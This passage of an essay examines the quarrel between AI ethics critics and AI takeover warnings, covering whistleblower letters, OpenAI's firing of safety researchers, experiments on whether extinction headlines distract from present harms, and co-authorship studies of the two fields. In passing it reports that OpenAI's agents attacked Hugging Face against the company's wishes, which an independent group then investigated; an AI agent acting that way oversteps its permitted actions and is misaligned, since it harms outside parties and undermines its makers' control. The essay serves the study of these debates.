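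The philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of testimonial injustice makes the complaint more exact. A person suffers testimonial injustice when listeners believe her less than they should because of a prejudice about the kind of person she is. A jury commits it by disbelieving an honest witness because he is Black. The prejudice has to cause the disbelief, so a truthful witness suffers no testimonial injustice if the jury doubts him because he was standing too far away to see.

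Hinton's remark on CNN doesn't fit this definition very well, because he could have believed all of Gebru's paper and still ranked the dangers as he did. The definition better fits the critics' complaint about the press and policymakers. Whittaker said it was notable "who seems easy to ignore", and described people's response to Hinton as "finally we're hearing it from the father, so it must be true". Her complaint is partly that people believed Hinton too readily, whereas Fricker is mainly concerned with people who are believed too little.

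The letter's signers gave two explanations for why people ignored them. The first was who they were, and they wrote of a long history of ignoring alarms from "anyone who is not a masculine tech executive". The second was their subject. They thought people treated their concerns as negligible because those concerns were real and present, not science fiction. Only the first would be testimonial injustice, since a white man who had spent ten years studying bias in loan decisions might also have had trouble getting on television.

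Hinton differed from Gebru in other ways that could explain the attention he received. He had won the Turing Award, and he was warning against his own life's work, which people tend to find convincing. He also spoke a few months after ChatGPT had made millions of people curious about AI, while Gebru's paper came out before most of them had heard of language models.

To show that prejudice mattered, researchers would have to separate it from these other causes. They could give journalists or officials the same warning under different names, with the same credentials, and ask how credible it seemed. They could also count how often the press quoted men and women of similar standing who gave similar warnings in the same year. Yoshua Bengio would be a useful comparison because, according to O'Brien, he had voiced concerns for years about jobs, automated weapons and biased data. The critics' case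 would be much stronger if the press had taken him seriously on bias while ignoring women who said the same. If it had largely ignored him as well, the subject and the timing would explain more of the difference.

There are some signs of unequal treatment. Joy Buolamwini told Rolling Stone that people often asked why she focused on Black women, although her research on facial recognition covered men and women with all skin tones. She asked in reply why nobody put that question to the many researchers who had focused on white men. The evidence on access to politicians is mixed. In the week of Hinton's interviews, the White House called in the heads of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to discuss the risks of AI. That summer, Buolamwini took part in a closed-door discussion with President Biden, where she raised the case of a Black man whom police had wrongfully arrested. Prejudice probably affected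 who got a hearing, but these examples don't show how much.

The letter's request does not depend on whether Hinton owed earlier critics support. A journalist who wants to know whether a border agency's software works fairly should talk to refugees and the people who study their cases, because they have evidence that Hinton lacks.

### Staff warnings after 2023

Hinton later gave other whistleblowers some of the support he had not given Gebru. On 4 June 2024, the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) called on AI companies to stop punishing staff who raise concerns about risk. Thirteen current and former employees signed it, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell endorsed it.

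The signers asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism, to let staff report concerns anonymously, and to let them raise concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets. If Google had accepted the last principle in 2020, telling Gebru to retract a paper on the risks of language models would have been hard to justify. The principle would have protected her less clearly over her email to colleagues about diversity, which she says her managers gave as the reason for ending her job. The signers did not name her, but they wrote that they were "not the first" to speak about these issues, and their list of risks began with the entrenchment of existing inequalities and ended with human extinction.

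The signatures also bear on Hinton's remark about leaving first. Six of the eight former employees gave their names, while four of the five current ones signed anonymously. People evidently find it easier to speak after they leave. But leaving does not always free them to speak. Hilton and colleagues also complained that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns, and asked companies not to threaten anyone's financial benefits in retaliation.

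Two years later, OpenAI fired three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October 2026, and the three published a letter a week later. OpenAI said that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the details (Emily Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

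The three gave more detailed accounts. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an independent non-profit OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on keeping AI models' written reasoning readable, so that humans can check what the models are doing. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

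Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni explained in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that she had been given this access for recruiting, and that the IT department had failed to remove it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she reported it to the executive within minutes.

We can't say who is right without knowing which rules OpenAI thinks they broke. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the company was developing its policies "in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. So the three may have broken a written rule while doing what their managers had treated as normal a month earlier. Google had also accused Mitchell of mishandling confidential information, and in both cases the accusation could be true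 without being the whole reason for the firing.

Whatever OpenAI's motive, the effect on other employees could be the one Whittaker described in 2023. Korbak and colleagues feared that their former co-workers were now afraid to speak, and asked the company to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. Wang wrote that unless employees took a stand, she did not think the three would be the last to go. She and her colleagues lost their jobs even though they had worked on the dangers of increasingly capable AI, which are much closer to Hinton's concerns than to Gebru's.

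## Whether warnings of takeover crowd out present harms, and how separate the two fields are

Hinton's critics also thought his warning did harm by distracting from problems that AI was already causing. This claim is separate from the question of which danger is graver, because a warning about takeover could draw attention away from other problems whether or not it is correct.

Whittaker told Fast Company that talk of machines wiping out humanity distracted people from "what's real on the ground", especially the fact that a few corporations decide what AI does and whom it serves. The next month she warned in an interview with the news site Context that the technology industry could have too much influence over the rules for AI. She thought meaningful regulation would have to come from demands by the people most at risk.

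In an interview with The Guardian (2023) on 22 May, Gebru focused on blame. She said that the conversation about AI taking over "ascribes agency to a tool rather than the humans building the tool". In her view, this lets builders blame the tool and say that nobody knows what it will do, even though they choose its characteristics and make it for profit. Pringle (2023), in *Ousted Google ethics executive sees A.I. as a 'gold rush'*, described this the same day as an objection to the theory that language models could one day think for themselves, but Gebru was mainly talking about who is responsible.

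Hinton gave her some grounds for this, because his warning came with praise for Google, one of the companies building AI. Gebru also told The Markup that describing models in human terms helps companies "relinquish their responsibility to build safe systems". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) points out that even the phrase "ChatGPT says" invites readers to imagine a speaker with intentions.

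But a system's makers can still be responsible for what it does on its own, just as a dog's owner has to answer for a bite even though the dog decided to bite. Freire and colleagues use the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some autonomy while people still set its objectives and the conditions of its use. OpenAI had not wanted its agent to attack Hugging Face, but the attack still led to a Senate investigation. People can therefore worry about what a system might do by itself and still hold the company that built it responsible.

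### The steps the claim needs

The distraction claim could be about public opinion or about institutions. It could mean that people who hear about takeover come to care less about discrimination and surveillance, or that editors, funders and legislators give takeover the space, money and time that present harms would otherwise have received. Institutions could shift this way even if public opinion stayed the same.

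Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. In their version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, lets companies steer debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. They ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it takes anything away from work on present harms.

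Investment shows why all three questions matter. Funding for generative AI, which produces things like text and images, grew almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. So the first step holds, but ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the alarm. Even if the alarm brought in money, some of it could have gone to work on present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues also answer the other three points. Executives have long dominated policy discussions in industries such as tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down. Whistleblowers alleged in a complaint that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop staff from reporting risks to regulators, which would be odd if frightening people helped the company. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

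Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported. They are right that its supporters have rarely shown that warnings of takeover draw attention away from present harms, but some of their replies are weak. They argue that executives had power before anyone worried about AI takeover, but warnings of extinction could still have given them more. They also point to Newsom's veto of a bill about catastrophe, but legislators had already spent time on that bill. Co-author Risto Uuk also works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, cleaning bias out of training data could help with present harms while doing little to prevent a takeover.

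### What headlines do to readers

The public-opinion part of the claim is fairly easy to test. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards.

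Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as an existential threat. Another read five about present harms, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

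The table gives the effects of reading the existential headlines. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. The p-values here include a correction for the number of tests, because testing dozens of hypotheses produces some apparent effects by luck.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
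|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
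| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. In the third study, participants in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them, but rated the impact of the two roughly equally.

The drop of 0.42 in the second study is what the distraction claim predicts, and its adjusted p-value of 0.051 is too close to the usual cut-off to dismiss. The third study found no drop, and its result deserves more weight because the study was larger and had each participant rate every statement, while the second used one randomly chosen statement for each kind of outcome. But the third study included only Americans, so it could not show whether the earlier drop came from the British half of the sample.

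These experiments are good evidence against the idea that reading about takeover makes people stop caring about bias or job losses, but they don't show what years of such headlines would do. Participants could also rate every risk as highly worrying, whereas newspapers and foundations have to choose between topics because their space and money are limited. None of the three main measures covered who controls AI, which Whittaker thought people were overlooking.

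Later research suggests that the public responds weakly to warnings of extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Existential risk had the least potential to mobilise them in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most. Internet searches for "AI extinction" had stayed very low throughout the publicity since 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were also close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

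Trippenbach and colleagues work for advocacy and communications groups that want more regulation, including against catastrophic risks. They recommend campaigning on everyday harms to create public demand for that regulation. This is almost the reverse of what Whittaker feared, because present harms would draw attention to AI risk in general. People who have worked on those harms for years might still wonder whether the campaigners would keep addressing them once the regulation had passed.

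### Editors, funders and legislators

The evidence on institutions is weaker. Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on an online review from late 2023, whose author worked in AI governance and was closer to the safety side. The review covered only the first months after Hinton's warning, but its author looked for evidence, which few people on either side had done.

It found no sign that funding had fallen. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR, Gebru's institute, a three-year grant of $1 million in 2021 and a two-year grant of $1.1 million in August 2023. Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League also received a larger grant that month than in 2021. In November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. Google searches for most AI ethics researchers and organisations held steady or rose, although interest in copyright may have fallen a little.

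The policy record was mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more distant dangers. But at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered threats to democracy, human rights and equality. This is probably the best example in favour of the distraction claim. The organisers said that national governments and existing international processes were better placed to deal with present harms, which is a reasonable division of labour if those bodies do deal with them.

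None of this shows what would have happened without the warnings. The Ford Foundation might have given DAIR even more, and it may have begun planning its August grants before Hinton left Google. A better test would compare funders or legislatures that took up existential risk with similar ones that did not, before and after 2023.

Warnings of takeover do not seem to have dominated news coverage. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 31,252 English-language articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to find the articles that described AI's effects and to sort the negative effects by type. Socioeconomic and environmental risks were the most covered category overall and in left-leaning American outlets, while right-leaning American outlets wrote most about malicious actors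 and misuse.

The sample left out articles behind paywalls, and Allaham and colleagues did not compare coverage before and after May 2023. Warnings of takeover could have displaced some coverage of discrimination without becoming the main subject. Still, the results make it hard to believe that journalists as a whole abandoned present harms.

For law, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* sorts about 1,000 documents by the risks they address, and its makers see an emphasis on the safety of AI models. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) explains that the map scores each document from 1 to 3 on each of 24 kinds of risk, and that good coverage requires several sentences that clearly address the risk.

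This evidence is limited, partly because the safety of a model is a much wider subject than takeover. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also warns that most of the documents are American proposals, and that the language models used to sort them tended to overstate coverage. The archive it used mostly leaves out general laws that also apply to AI. A law against discrimination could cover a biased hiring system without appearing in the map, so present harms may look more neglected than they are.

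The technology industry may be a stronger competitor for legislators' attention than either field. Trippenbach and colleagues expect American policy to favour the industry and faster development unless the public mobilises, because of the industry's lobbying and the Trump administration's outlook. If so, Whittaker was right to worry about corporate influence, even if that influence does not come mainly from talk of takeover.

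### Who writes papers with whom

Competition for attention would matter less if the same people worked on both kinds of danger. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1 per cent of co-authorship links stayed within either safety or ethics. If two groups of about the same size mixed at random, roughly half of the links would stay within a group.

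That separation is real, but the figure should be interpreted with care. Roytburg and Miller classified papers by keywords and counted an author as mixed if their papers contained keywords from both lists. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent were mixed, a surprisingly large share for a field that is supposed to have split in two.

The percentages suggest that the calculation left out mixed authors or assigned each of them to one side. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5 per cent of safety authors' links were with other safety authors, and 68.2 per cent of ethics authors' links were with other ethics authors. If there were 100 links between the two groups, these rates would require about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics. Then 491 of the 591 links would stay within a group. That is 83.1 per cent, the same as the overall figure, with no links left over for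 a third group.

The keywords also separate the two fields imprecisely. "Interpretability" and "AI transparency" counted as safety terms, while "transparency" on its own counted as an ethics term. A researcher could be classed as a mixed author because of word choice, so the 51 per cent may overstate how many people work on both. Roytburg and Miller used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, but they still labelled the remaining papers by keyword.

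Roytburg and Miller claim that 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the fields, but their detailed results are about authors. The 5 per cent of authors with the most co-authors lay on 88.1 per cent of the shortest chains linking a safety author to an ethics author. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. Most of the concentration therefore has little to do with safety and ethics, and arises because a few people in any research network have a great many co-authors.

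In another of their tests, 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with the 21.5 per cent they would expect from random labels. Only 15.0 per cent of ethics–ethics pairs were that close, so by this measure ethics researchers were slightly better connected to safety researchers than to one another.

### Silence in papers and a quarrel in public

Co-authorship can't show whether researchers discuss each other's ideas. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied this directly in 3,555 papers. The ethics papers came from that field's two main conferences, and the safety papers from an earlier collection of published papers and the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

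They had GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI language model, score each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engaged with the other field and on how far it combined the two fields' ideas. They then sorted the papers into four groups. Of the papers, 95.4 per cent mentioned the other field only in passing or not at all. The remaining groups were 72 papers that presented both fields' concerns without much discussion, 59 that tried to connect them while discussing their differences, and 32 that confronted the other field outright.

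Twenty-six ethics papers (1.48 per cent) were confrontational, compared with six safety papers (0.34 per cent). Some of these ethics papers argued that fears of losing control assume abilities that AI systems in use often lack, and others argued that such fears distract from present harms. Safety papers mentioned ethics more often than ethics papers mentioned safety, but usually only in passing. Three-quarters of ethics papers and 60 per cent of safety papers never mentioned the other field.

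Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model's work by scoring 272 papers themselves. These were all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rare groups and 100 of the others. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas, which is not very good. They then read the model's reasons wherever they had disagreed with it and changed their own scores if the reasons convinced them. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but the model's reasons had influenced the revised scores, so the first pair of numbers is the better guide to its reliability.

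An error of a few percentage points would not change the main finding, since the papers classed as "disengagement" outnumber the rest by about 20 to one. The name of that group is more misleading, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scoring also includes papers in which the subject never comes up. Someone who has found a better way to measure bias in loan decisions, for example, has no particular reason to discuss takeover.

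In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse what guests said about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast. Existential risk was the most polarised subject. When they paired optimistic and pessimistic conclusions from different guests, 82 per cent of the pairs on existential risk contradicted each other, compared with 37 per cent on jobs and 26 per cent on human relationships. On existential risk and jobs, guests disagreed mostly about causes and forecasts, and less about values.

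The contrast between optimists and pessimists helps explain how fields that mostly ignore each other in print can quarrel loudly, although those groups are not the same as ethics and safety researchers. An interviewer can bring up one critic's warning while talking to another, as Tapper did, and a podcast host has good reason to pursue a disagreement, but a conference paper usually has to answer one narrow question. The quarrel may also be livelier on social media and in online forums, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not study.

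### The case for working on shared problems

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want researchers to look for problems that both fields need to solve, even if they still disagree about which dangers matter most. One such problem is that safeguards can interfere with each other. Methods for making a language model less toxic can make it treat marginalised groups worse. Bender and colleagues had warned of the same problem with word filters. A safety team that tests only whether the model still produces abuse would miss that harm.

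Researchers in both fields also question whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks never define what they are measuring. Safety researchers have found that a probe meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true may only be detecting whether the sentence contains a negation. Roytburg and Miller propose tests that would require a model to resist attempts to get around its safeguards while treating different groups fairly.

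The two fields cooperate less on technical work than on values. About a fifth of the papers that ignored the other field dealt with making systems robust against attack, but none of the 59 papers that connected the fields did. Public oversight came up in 13 of the 38 safety papers that connected the fields, but in only one of the 21 ethics papers that did, even though Whittaker and Gebru both wanted outside pressure on companies.

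Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh admit that sharing problems will not resolve every disagreement between the two fields. Some of the fields' proposals may be incompatible, and cooperation could weaken criticism that should stay strong. They also left out funding, which they think may be one of the main causes of confrontation. A safety researcher and an ethics researcher could agree on how to test a model and still compete for the same grant.
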